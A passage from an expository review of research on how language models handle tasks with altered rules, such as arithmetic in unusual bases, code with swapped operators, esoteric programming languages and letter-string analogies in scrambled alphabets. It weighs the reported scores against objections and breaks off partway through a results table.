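Asking for a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its steps before answering, helped in most cases but not all. In altered SET, GPT-4 scored 21% when it answered directly and 61% with written steps. In base 9, its score rose from 23.4% to 38.6%. But written steps lowered its score from 82.3% to 60.2% in base 8, and from 39.8% to 20.4% on an ordinary ukulele.

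Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for such losses. A model asked to think step by step may treat an easy problem as a hard one. Or it may have memorised answers without being able to derive them, so it makes mistakes when it has to write out the steps. The base-8 figures fit the second explanation but don't rule out the first.

Written steps can also narrow the gap by lowering the score under the ordinary rules. In the word-order task, the gap fell from about 22 points with direct answers to 7 points with steps, mostly because GPT-4's score on ordinary English fell from 88% to 76%.

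Worked examples made a much larger difference for addition. Each example in the prompt solved a sum in the relevant base column by column, including the carry. GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums changed as follows.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
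| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Sixteen examples cut the base-9 gap from 59.6 to 11.5 points. One example almost closed the gap in base 8. In bases 11 and 16, the first example made performance worse, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits.

Wu and colleagues rightly stress that a gap remained in three of the four bases and that the gains were levelling off. Still, a model without any general method of adding would be unlikely to go from 39% to 88% after sixteen examples. The examples may have supplied some of the single-digit sums the model lacked, as well as reminding it of the method. Sixteen two-digit sums contain up to 32 single-digit sums, and base 9 has only 45 if the order of the two digits doesn't matter.

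### Objections to the study

Wu and colleagues discuss several objections to their reading of the results, and their replies vary in strength.

One objection is that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules. The reply that people would cope given enough time is untested. Wu and colleagues add that worked examples could count as giving a model more to work with, and that the gap remained even with them. But the examples removed four-fifths of the base-9 gap, so this result supports the objection at least as much as the reply.

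Another objection is that the result is trivial, because a model should do best on the version it has seen most often. Wu and colleagues answer that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it to a new base, much as physicists can use mathematics to work out what would happen in a universe unlike ours. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, similarly argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* that someone who can reason about addition can solve any addition problem, not just 23 + 37. These arguments show why the question is worth asking, though the direction of the result is still unsurprising. But nobody could have predicted the size of the drops, which differed greatly between tasks, and it wasn't obvious that the effect would persist. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave problems with rules contrary to fact to newer models trained by reinforcement learning,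 in which a model receives rewards for good answers. The accuracy of one model with 7 billion weights dropped from 74.8% to 41.2%.

A better prompt might also close the gap. Wu and colleagues think this is unlikely because the gap appeared across tasks with very different prompts, but their own worked examples had already closed it for addition in base 8.

In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) pursued the idea further with a slightly later version of GPT-4 and the same kind of sums. They had the model solve practice problems and state each small fact it used, such as a single-digit sum in base 9. They then added a list of the facts that often appeared in correct solutions to the test prompt. With the list, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from 75.0% to 86.1% in base 9, from 52.8% to 88.9% in base 11 and from 83.3% to 100% in base 16. Without it, GPT-4 scored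 99.1% in base 10. Each percentage appears to come from only 36 sums, so the rise in base 9 would be just four more correct answers, but the rise in base 11 is too large to dismiss.

When Zhu and colleagues examined mistakes in base 16 by hand, they found that 81% were wrong facts about what two digits add up to. The model's method of adding column by column was mostly sound. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 still tended to use base-10 facts when its chain-of-thought prompt included a list of rules from GPT-4, and that the list raised its average accuracy in the unusual bases only from 20.8% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose more, from 20.5% to 32.2%, when a separate prompt handled looking up the rules.

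In *Inductive or Deductive?*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed models eight solved problems without naming the rule, asked them to write a program that solved such problems, and ran the program on new ones, so the models did not have to do the calculation. The programs were almost perfectly accurate on most tasks, including addition in other bases, word order and compass directions. The same models did much worse when they were given the rule and had to apply it themselves. Python has a built-in way to convert numerals from other bases, so for addition the models had to do little more than identify the base. Even so, the result shows that a model can recognise an unfamiliar rule and express it precisely but still be unable to apply it reliably.

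The last objection is that the altered task may be harder. Wu and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty equal but didn't always succeed, and they don't discuss SET. Under the usual rule, two cards determine the third, so a player can work it out without looking at the other cards. The altered rule allows two possible numbers for the third card, so the player also has to check which candidate is among the twelve cards. A model that worked out both candidates and picked one without checking would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 61%, so failing to check could account for much of the fall in its score.

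Sometimes an altered task is harder because it also requires a separate skill, such as counting. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on analogies with a scrambled alphabet once it could use code to count letters.

Extra difficulty is a much less plausible explanation for the 89-point drop in accuracy on the room task. The prompt defines the directions in both the default and altered versions, and the solver only has to look up each direction and place the object, so the altered version requires no additional step. This drop is better evidence that models keep applying a default rule than the base-9 result is, although people cite base 9 more often.

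### Why reasoning and reciting form a continuum

Wu and colleagues conclude that models can both reason and recite, to varying degrees, although the study's title presents these as alternatives. If GPT-4 had only recited, it should have failed almost completely under altered rules, and there would have been little reason to expect its scores under the usual and altered rules to rise and fall together. Its scores should have fallen only slightly if it had used only general methods, and how common a rule was shouldn't have mattered.

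A model between these extremes might recall the answers to some problems and work out others. Or it might follow a general method that uses memorised facts, such as adding column by column with a table of single-digit sums that is reliable only in base 10. The addition errors that Zhu and colleagues examined suggest the second kind of mixture. There is less evidence for the other tasks because Wu and colleagues report how many answers were wrong, but not how many of those were default answers. Other researchers could count the default answers in the published responses.

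MIT News described the base-9 failures as showing "a lack of generalizable addition ability". That claim is stronger than the study's own, and it is hard to reconcile with a score of 88.4% after sixteen examples.

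## New rules for arithmetic, code and simple games

GPT-4, which wasn't a reasoning model, got 39% of its base-9 sums right in 2023. Since 2025, researchers have tested reasoning models on new rules. Some prompts state the rule (the deductive setting), while others only show solved examples, and the model has to infer the rule (the inductive setting). Recent models usually apply a stated rule correctly in short problems but are much less reliable in long ones.

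### Nine ways to alter a sum

O'Brien and colleagues built their benchmark, MatheMagic, from GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose solutions contain short calculations such as 15 + 4 = 19. They chose a popular source because a model has probably memorised many of these results. A program alters each calculation in one of nine ways, so a model that repeats a memorised result will usually be wrong. The table shows what each alteration does to 123 + 10, which is ordinarily 133.

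| Alteration | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap operators | + means × | 1,230 |
| Swap two digits | 1 and 2 trade places | 133 |
| Reverse digits | 123 becomes 321 | 223 |
| Rotate digits | 123 becomes 312 | 331 |
| Add a constant | Add 5 to the result | 138 |
| Negate the result | Put a minus sign in front | −133 |
| Take a remainder | Divide the result by 11 | 1 |
| Substitute a cosine | cos 60° replaces the first number | 10.5 |
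| Change the base | Write the result in base 8 | 205 |

To reverse the digits, the solver turns 123 and 10 into 321 and 01, adds them to get 322, and reverses that to get 223. To change the base, the solver adds 123 and 10 as usual to get 133, then writes that in base 8 as 205 (2 × 64 + 0 × 8 + 5). Only the answer is in base 8, whereas in the 2023 test all the numbers were in the new base.

The digit swap in the table is one of the roughly 20% of questions whose ordinary answer is still right. The sum becomes 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping the digits back gives 133, the ordinary answer.

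O'Brien and colleagues used five random seeds to generate five test sets of 405 questions each. They told every model that mathematical notation had changed, then gave it the rule, solved examples, both or neither. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano are reasoning models. The other three models wrote out their steps because the prompt asked them to.

| Model | Neither | 512 examples | Rule | Rule and 512 examples |
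|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9% | 65.2% | 83.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 38.7% | 63.5% | 72.2% |

The prompts for the first column didn't reveal the new rule, so those scores don't show a failure to reason. Three of the models scored exactly 19.8%, which suggests that they gave the ordinary answer almost every time. If so, their accuracy under the usual rules was close to 100%, and GPT-5's fell by about 16 points when it was given the new rule alone and by about 4 points when it was also given examples.

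The rule alone helped most models more than 512 examples did, but the examples helped GPT-5 slightly more. One reason may be that some of the rules were ambiguous. The prompt for the change of base reads "The numeral system was changed to base 8." A careful reader could take this to mean that 123 and 10 are already written in base 8. Their sum would then be 133, which is also the ordinary answer and which MatheMagic marks as wrong. The general instructions add to the confusion because they call for "decimal numbers only". Solved examples would clear this up. If the nine alterations are equally common, the change of base makes up 11% of the questions, so misreadings of this one rule could account for much of the difference between GPT-5's scores with the rule alone and with examples.

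### From ordinary answers to new mistakes

O'Brien and colleagues examined the errors of Qwen2.5 72B in the inductive setting, with zero, eight and 512 examples. As they added examples, the model gave fewer answers that followed the old rule, more that were correct under the new rule, and more that were wrong under both. The researchers conclude that the model moved from ignoring the new rule to trying to apply it and making mistakes.

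Some of these new mistakes probably came from guessing the wrong rule rather than misapplying the right one. When the researchers stated the rule as well as giving 512 examples, the model's score rose from 51.1% to 81.8%, so well over half of its errors disappeared.

The alterations also differed in difficulty. The model did well at adding a constant and negating the result, which each require one easy step after an ordinary sum. It struggled to change the base. Even after 512 examples, it often gave the ordinary answer when it had to swap or reverse digits. Unusually, stating the rule lowered the model's score on rotation. Many rotations leave a number unchanged, so the model had been scoring points by giving the ordinary answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that telling a model about a new rule may bias it towards changing the answer, even when the answer should stay the same.

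Smaller models sometimes fail to apply a rule even when the prompt states it. In one problem from *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, the prompt put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, which would make 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. The model kept to the usual order. Across all the problems with changed rules, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.0%, compared with 64.2% on ordinary problems.

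Extra training in mathematics didn't help with MatheMagic. With 64 examples and no stated rule, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%. The version trained further on mathematics scored 20.4%, about what it would get by always giving ordinary answers, and it did better with only eight examples, scoring 25.3%. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the extra training fitted the model to ordinary mathematics and damaged its more general reasoning.

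That explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on this one pair of models. Both versions of the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B stayed near 20%, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the training. The comparison also covers only the inductive setting. A model that is bad at inferring a rule from examples might still apply the rule well when it is stated.

### Training on the altered rules

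O'Brien and colleagues also tried to train a model to infer altered rules from examples. They trained the general Qwen2.5 7B on 2,500 prompts for each alteration. Each prompt contained eight solved examples but did not state the rule. If the model learned to infer rules from examples, it should improve on new questions and perhaps on alterations missing from its training.

Training the model on all nine alterations raised its accuracy on the training questions by as much as 60.6 points. Gains on new questions were generally much smaller, except for negation, which gained 55.1 points. Accuracy on new questions fell by 21.4 points for swapped digits and 14.3 points for rotated digits.

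Training the model on a single alteration made it worse at the others. When it was trained on eight of the nine alterations and tested on the remaining one, its accuracy fell by 25.5 points for swapping digits, but rose by 0.4 points for taking a remainder and by 31.3 points for negation. The model could have learned negation just by noticing that every example had its sign reversed.

These results are good evidence that this training didn't produce a general ability to infer rules, but weaker evidence that no training could, because the model was fairly small and all its training prompts came from a single random seed. The seed determines details such as which constant to add, so the prompts may have been less varied than you would expect from their number.

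### Soccer with the scoring reversed

MatheMagic's alterations often add steps to a calculation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an unfamiliar rule from the effect of extra work. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that needs only counting. Two teams take five shots each at a net. The prompt contains the rules and a commentary in which each shot is equally likely to hit or miss, and the model has to work out who won.

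In one altered version, a team scores when it misses. In another, the lowest score wins. In others, teams earn ice cream or cars instead of points, or shoot a net at a ball. The last version combines scoring for misses with shooting a net at a ball. The researchers gave 14 models 100 prompts for each set of rules. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, got every question right.

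The other 12 models averaged 95.8% under the ordinary rules, 89.2% when misses scored and 88.7% in the combined version. They averaged between 94% and 97% on the remaining versions. Three of those versions couldn't have revealed a model that ignored the new rule, because the team with more hits still wins whether teams earn points, cars or ice cream, and whatever they shoot at.

Awarding points for misses and letting the lowest score win always produce the same winner, the team with fewer hits. A model that ignored either rule would be right only when the teams tied, which happens in about 25% of matches. Yet awarding points for misses lowered accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points, while letting the lowest score win lowered it by only about 1. This is probably because a model applies the lowest-score rule once, at the end, but has to apply the rule about misses to all ten shots, which gives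 it more chances to count hits instead.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% to 48% when misses scored, while GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 100%. The task is too easy to reveal much about stronger models.

### Why solved examples lowered the scores

Albright and colleagues also put three solved matches in the prompt before the match in question, and nearly every model did worse. Average accuracy across all 14 models and all the sets of rules fell from 94.6% to 81.8%. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest that the models may have been unfamiliar with this style of prompt.

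Part of the drop in scores comes from the choice of questions. The earlier prompts were ranked by how many models had answered them correctly, and only the harder half was kept. Both the three examples and the question the model had to answer came from this half. The models therefore faced a harder test than before and would have scored lower even if the examples had made no difference.

Selecting the harder half of the questions can at most double the error rate, even if that half contains every original error. When misses scored, the error rate rose from 9.3% to 22.2%, so the choice of questions could explain most of the rise. Under the ordinary rules it rose from 3.6% to 15.4%, more than four times as high, so the examples themselves must have caused some of the increase. They may have led models to name a winner without counting first, or models may have mixed up the four commentaries.

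Most of this harm has little to do with altered rules, since accuracy fell by almost as much under the ordinary rules (11.8 points) as when misses scored (12.9 points). DeepSeek-R1 is an exception. With examples, its accuracy dropped from 100% to 98% under the ordinary rules but to 88% when misses scored. Harder questions are a poor explanation for its drop, because it had made no mistakes on the original questions.

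### Code in which plus means minus

Programs are useful for testing altered rules because researchers can define exactly what each symbol does. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models short programs in a small C-like language and a complete set of formal rules for running them. The models had to work out the final value of every variable.

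The researchers altered the language in two ways. The first swaps the meanings of familiar operators, so + subtracts and − adds. It also swaps multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", and "and" with "or". The second replaces the operators and keywords with characters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script, and the rules define what each character means.

In both versions, the model has to look up what the symbols mean. Only the first version also conflicts with what the model has learned about them, so the version with new symbols controls for the difficulty of looking up meanings. The table gives accuracy on 162 human-written programs with a median length of 19 lines.

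| Model | Usual symbols | New symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, writing out steps | 78% | 38% | 2% |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 93% | 72% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

For the first four models, swapped symbols were much harder than new ones. Extra work can't easily explain this difference, because new symbols require at least as much looking up. The difference is some of the best evidence that a familiar meaning can interfere with following a stated rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 3 points, so this isn't true of every model.

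Most models also passed a comprehension check in which they matched formal rules to plain-English descriptions, with five options for each. But the notation still affected scores. With swapped symbols, QwQ 32B scored 71% when the rules used the notation behind the table above, and 7% when they used a more detailed notation that splits each calculation into smaller steps. With the usual symbols, it scored 98% in both notations.

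Thimmaiah and colleagues then tried longer programs. On programs translated from C++, with a median of 106 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% with the usual symbols and 85% with swapped ones. On randomly generated programs, with a median of 794 lines, it scored 69% and 26%. Programs in both sets took a similar number of steps to run, with medians of 180 and 190, so the much larger gap in the second set probably comes more from the difficulty of following a long, deeply nested program than from the number of calculations.

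*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, seems to contradict the main result. It used the same language but set an easier task, predicting whether a program runs and, if it doesn't, which rule it breaks. The models tested were open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families. On the short programs, new symbols this time lowered scores more than swapped ones did, by a median of 32 points versus 19.

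The choice of errors probably explains the reversal. One sixth of the programs are valid, and the rest are split equally among five errors: dividing by zero, taking a remainder after division by zero, using an undeclared variable, putting "break" outside a loop, and putting "continue" outside a loop. Only ordinary division uses a symbol that the swap changes, so a model that ignored the swap would lose only about 17 percentage points. The strongest models lost about that much or slightly more; DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, for example, fell from 99% to 77%. The new symbols also replace "break" and "continue", so they affect more of the answers than the swap does.

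The scoring also counts some nearly correct replies as wrong. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B identified the error in a five-line program, a remainder after division by zero, but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so Marinov and colleagues marked the reply wrong.

### Programming languages that models have rarely seen

Researchers can also use an existing language that is rare in training data, but this tests the use of new rules only if the model is shown them. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers Form, a language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, none of the tested models, including GLM-5.2 with its 756 billion weights, wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks. That result shows a lack of knowledge, because nobody had told the models the rules. GLM-5.2 still completed 40.6% of a second set of 32 tasks that depended less on features specific to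 Form.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) did supply documentation. Its 80 problems range from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and models had to solve them in five programming languages designed to be strange. Brainfuck has eight commands and a row of memory cells. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as code. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the five languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached 11.2% in Befunge-98, where programs run across a two-dimensional grid. It solved 2.5% of the problems in Brainfuck when it had one attempt and no solved examples, and none in Whitespace.

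Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores to how rarely these languages appear in training data. But the languages are also hard to use. Even adding two numbers in Brainfuck takes a loop that repeatedly subtracts 1 from one cell and adds 1 to another. A new language therefore changes the solving procedure as well as the rules, so a drop from 100% to 2.5% can't measure how well a model transfers its skill.

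A later experiment with the same problems produced very different scores. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models as coding agents, which can edit files and run programs. The agents could test their code any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% of the problems in Brainfuck and all of them in Befunge-98, Whitespace and Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% across the four languages.

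The earlier failures therefore didn't mean GPT-5.4 couldn't work with these rules. Feedback alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the 11.2% in the first study already included up to five rounds of corrections. The agents had far more opportunity to experiment and could keep useful code from one problem to the next.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the difficult code instead of writing it themselves. On one problem, Opus 4.6 directly wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, and this code passed every test. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 dropped from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 dropped from 64 to 27.

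Writing a Python program that generates Brainfuck lets the agent work in a familiar language, much like converting a base-9 sum to base 10 and back. The agent still has to get the rules of the new language right, because the Python program must turn each operation into working Brainfuck.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 of the Brainfuck problems, and a written description of the successful strategy didn't raise its score. A small library of Python functions for generating Brainfuck raised it to 64. Sonnet could use the method once it had the basic tools, so its main difficulty was probably building them. The same library raised the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's score only from 4 to 7. More test runs helped Opus but not Haiku. Sharma and colleagues conclude that extra time and tools help only agents that already have a workable strategy.

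## Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Access to Python also mattered in an older dispute about whether language models can reason by analogy. GPT-3 did well on analogy puzzles made from strings of letters in the ordinary alphabet, but GPT models did badly once researchers scrambled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy, and others that the models failed only because they couldn't count.

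### One puzzle in two alphabets

A letter-string analogy shows one string of letters turning into another and asks for the same change to a new string. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles in the 1980s as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. Here is an easy one:

```
a b c d → a b c e
i j k l → ?
```

Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter of the first string moves on by one place. The next puzzle is the same except that it uses a scrambled alphabet, which the prompt lists in full:

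```
places 1–8:    x y l k w b f z
places 9–16:   t n j r q a h v
places 17–26:  g m u o p d i c s e

x y l k → x y l w
t n j r → ?
```

In this alphabet w follows k, so the last letter is again replaced by the next one. The letter after r is q, so the answer is t n j q. The strings occupy the same positions in both puzzles (1 to 4 and 9 to 12), and only the order of the alphabet has changed. A solver who found the rule but went back to the ordinary alphabet would write t n j s.

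In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, so x y l k becomes x y l b and t n j r becomes t n j a. Researchers call this an interval size of 2.

The puzzles have no single right answer. Someone could read the first one as "replace the last letter with e" and answer i j k e. The studies in this dispute count only the more abstract answer as correct. Most of them use six kinds of change:

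| Change | Example in the ordinary alphabet |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e |

### GPT-3 against students

The original claim comes from *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which appeared in a journal in July 2023. The paper tested GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy: letter strings, grids of digits, pairs of words, and short stories. The human scores came from students at the University of California, Los Angeles, except on the word pairs, where they came from online participants and earlier studies. GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the tasks, but the students were clearly better at the stories.

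On letter-string puzzles, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of the 57 students who took part. For example, if the students had scored 50%, GPT-3 would have scored about 64%. GPT-3 also did well on puzzles that go from letters to words. In one, a b c becomes a b d, so "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues inferred that GPT-3 had "an abstract notion of successorship that can be flexibly generalized between different domains".

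If that is right, GPT-3 should also be able to apply the idea of "next" to an unfamiliar alphabet printed in the prompt. There was already some reason for doubt, because its accuracy dropped when the researchers wrote the puzzles as full sentences or left out a short introductory line.

### People stay accurate and GPT models don't

In *Response*, first posted in August 2023, Hodel and West (2024) objected that letter-string puzzles appear on several web pages, so GPT-3 might have been repeating familiar patterns. They devised the scrambled alphabet shown above. Each of 121 students at the University of Washington attempted 18 puzzles: six ordinary ones, six with an interval of 2, and six with an interval of 2 and the scrambled alphabet. GPT-3 attempted 50 puzzles of each kind in each setting.

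With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of puzzle. Its accuracy held up on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, where the answer reuses only letters already in the string. The students did about equally well in all three settings. This surprised Webb, who had expected the changed puzzles to be much harder for people too.

The students never saw the scrambled alphabet without the larger interval, so their scores don't show the effect of each change separately. The comprehension check was weak. It reused the scrambled puzzles with an interval of 1, and Hodel and West counted GPT-3 as having coped with the alphabet if it kept about 30% of its original accuracy.

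Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, made seven alphabets of each kind, and added alphabets of symbols such as * and #. They tested 136 people recruited online. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the work to 263 people and more complex puzzles. A complex puzzle might double every letter in the second string, so the solver has to turn i i j j k k l l into i i j j k k m m. The table shows average accuracy over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

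| Added complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across the alphabets, while the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply, most of all with symbols. On the complex puzzles, people and models both did badly even in the ordinary alphabet, so their accuracy couldn't fall as far. People also did much worse on puzzles with one complication when the alphabet consisted of symbols. GPT-3's 33.3% slightly overstates its accuracy because it leaves out the symbol alphabets.

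The models' accuracy on simple puzzles fell gradually as more letters moved, as it would if they relied partly on the ordinary alphabet. Each alphabet has 25 pairs of neighbouring letters, or 175 across seven alphabets. When two letters moved in each alphabet, 147 of those pairs contained no moved letter, so the ordinary alphabet still gave the right neighbour. When 20 letters moved, only 11 did. Many of the puzzles in the mildly scrambled alphabets could therefore be solved using the ordinary alphabet, so the scores on them understate the effect of a new order.

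*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same gradual fall in an open model, Llama-3.1 70B. The paper also compares the model's internal activity on these puzzles with its activity on other tasks that involve the idea of "next". The activity formed a separate cluster for each task. A general concept of "next" should have produced more overlap, though the researchers caution that differences between the prompts could explain the separation.

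### The counting explanation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the scrambled alphabet, which takes precise counting, and that language models are known to count badly. On this view, the puzzles measure counting, so a low score is weak evidence that a model reasons poorly by analogy.

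The researchers tested a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 on Hodel and West's alphabet and recruited 99 people for an interval of 1 and another 97 for an interval of 2. GPT-4 got 21.7% of the puzzles right when it answered directly. It did somewhat better when it wrote out its steps, but still much worse than the people. When it could also write and run code, it did about as well as they did. Without being told to count or use code, it typically wrote a few lines of Python to look up each letter's position. When the researchers told this version not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so running code accounted for the improvement.

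The researchers also checked that the puzzles hadn't leaked into the training data. GPT-4 with code did just as well on a second scrambled alphabet, newly made up for this check. Without code, an older GPT-4 whose training data ended before Hodel and West published did about as badly as the newer one.

The first version of the reply lists GPT-4's errors by type of puzzle. With ten puzzles of each type at each interval, subtracting the errors gives the number it solved with code:

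| Change | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| All (out of 60) | 40 | 30 |

GPT-4's score of 1 out of 10 is good evidence for the counting explanation. It used code to measure the interval only in its one success. In the nine failures, it wrongly assumed that the letters were one place apart.

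Counting doesn't explain the low scores on fixing and sorting, because a program that knows every letter's position can easily put the letters in order. Strict marking explains some of the errors, since in 16 of the 20 wrong answers on fixing and 6 of the 14 on sorting, GPT-4 had followed a different rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters. In a sample of wrong answers from their own study, Lewis and Mitchell found a valid alternative rule behind 39% of people's errors, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. When GPT-4 could run code, its errors looked more like people's.

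### Is counting part of the analogy?

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the premise that solvers need to know each letter's position in the alphabet. To get from t n j r to t n j q, a solver needs to know that w follows k and that q follows r, but not that r is the twelfth letter. They also pointed out that the puzzles' inventors had deliberately kept arithmetic out of them.

The comprehension checks support this. They gave each model an alphabet and asked which letter comes after, or before, a given one. In pairs that included a moved letter, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly almost every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. GPT-3 scored 82% for the next letter, and GPT-3.5 scored 75% for the previous one. GPT-4 could therefore take a single step along an unfamiliar alphabet, which is all that most of the simple puzzles require, but it averaged only 45% on those puzzles.

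But the check gives the relation to use, whereas in the puzzle the solver has to infer it from the fact that w comes right after k. GPT-4 seems to have been poor at this. When Webb and colleagues asked it for the interval between two letters no more than two places apart, it was right 10.8% of the time. Guessing among the few possible intervals would have done better, although GPT-4 may not have had the information to limit its guesses to those.

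So the disagreement is about whether noticing the relation between k and w is part of counting or part of analogy. Counting is a reasonable description when the interval is 2, but a strained one when it is 1, because the two letters are next to each other in the prompt. Finding the relation between two items is also a large part of what people usually mean by reasoning by analogy.

Running code does more than fill in a missing count. Once a program has replaced the letters with their positions, the scrambled puzzle becomes

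```
1 2 3 4     → 1 2 3 5
9 10 11 12  → ?
```

which is an ordinary number puzzle. The unfamiliar order was the altered rule, and it has gone.

Webb and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that people also solve hard problems by recasting them in a familiar form, and that GPT-4 did so without being told. This is a fair defence of GPT-4 with code, and their 2022 study had even recommended letter strings as a test of the ability to recast a problem. But that study's claim was about GPT-3, which answered immediately from a one-line prompt, and a result from a later model with a programming tool can't support that claim.

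Researchers differ on which demands of a task are part of analogical reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, treat a demand as auxiliary if it lowers scores and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. They think counting may qualify. People also have to keep track of steps along the alphabet, but this is easier for them because they can look back at it as they go. By contrast, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, attributes the models' difficulty to recalling relevant knowledge, abstracting a pattern and recasting the problem, and treats all three as parts of analogy itself.

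Experiments that test the counting skill and the analogies on the same models can tell us more here than definitions can. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models on five simple puzzles in each of three alphabets. The children saw the Greek letters and symbols as a "secret code".

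| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children scored lower than most of the models in the Latin alphabet, but their scores didn't drop in the other two. Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which symbol comes one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did well at this in all three alphabets, so difficulty stepping through a list doesn't explain why its puzzle score fell 22 points. Llama did badly on this task only with the symbols, where its puzzle score also collapsed, so the same difficulty is a plausible explanation for Llama's drop. The models could reply with only a few characters, so they couldn't write out a chain of thought.

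Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 also did worse when they changed a task that doesn't involve stepping along an alphabet. In the digit grids from the 2022 study, the solver fills in a missing entry, which is always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell put the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected its accuracy. Poor counting was an obstacle for GPT-4, but it explains only some of these failures.

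### The retest of November 2026

All of these models answered without long reasoning. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) repeated the scrambled-alphabet test with five recent models. Each model attempted 100 puzzles of each of the six types at each interval, 1,200 in all. GPT-5.4 ran at high effort and the others at their default settings.

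| Model | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
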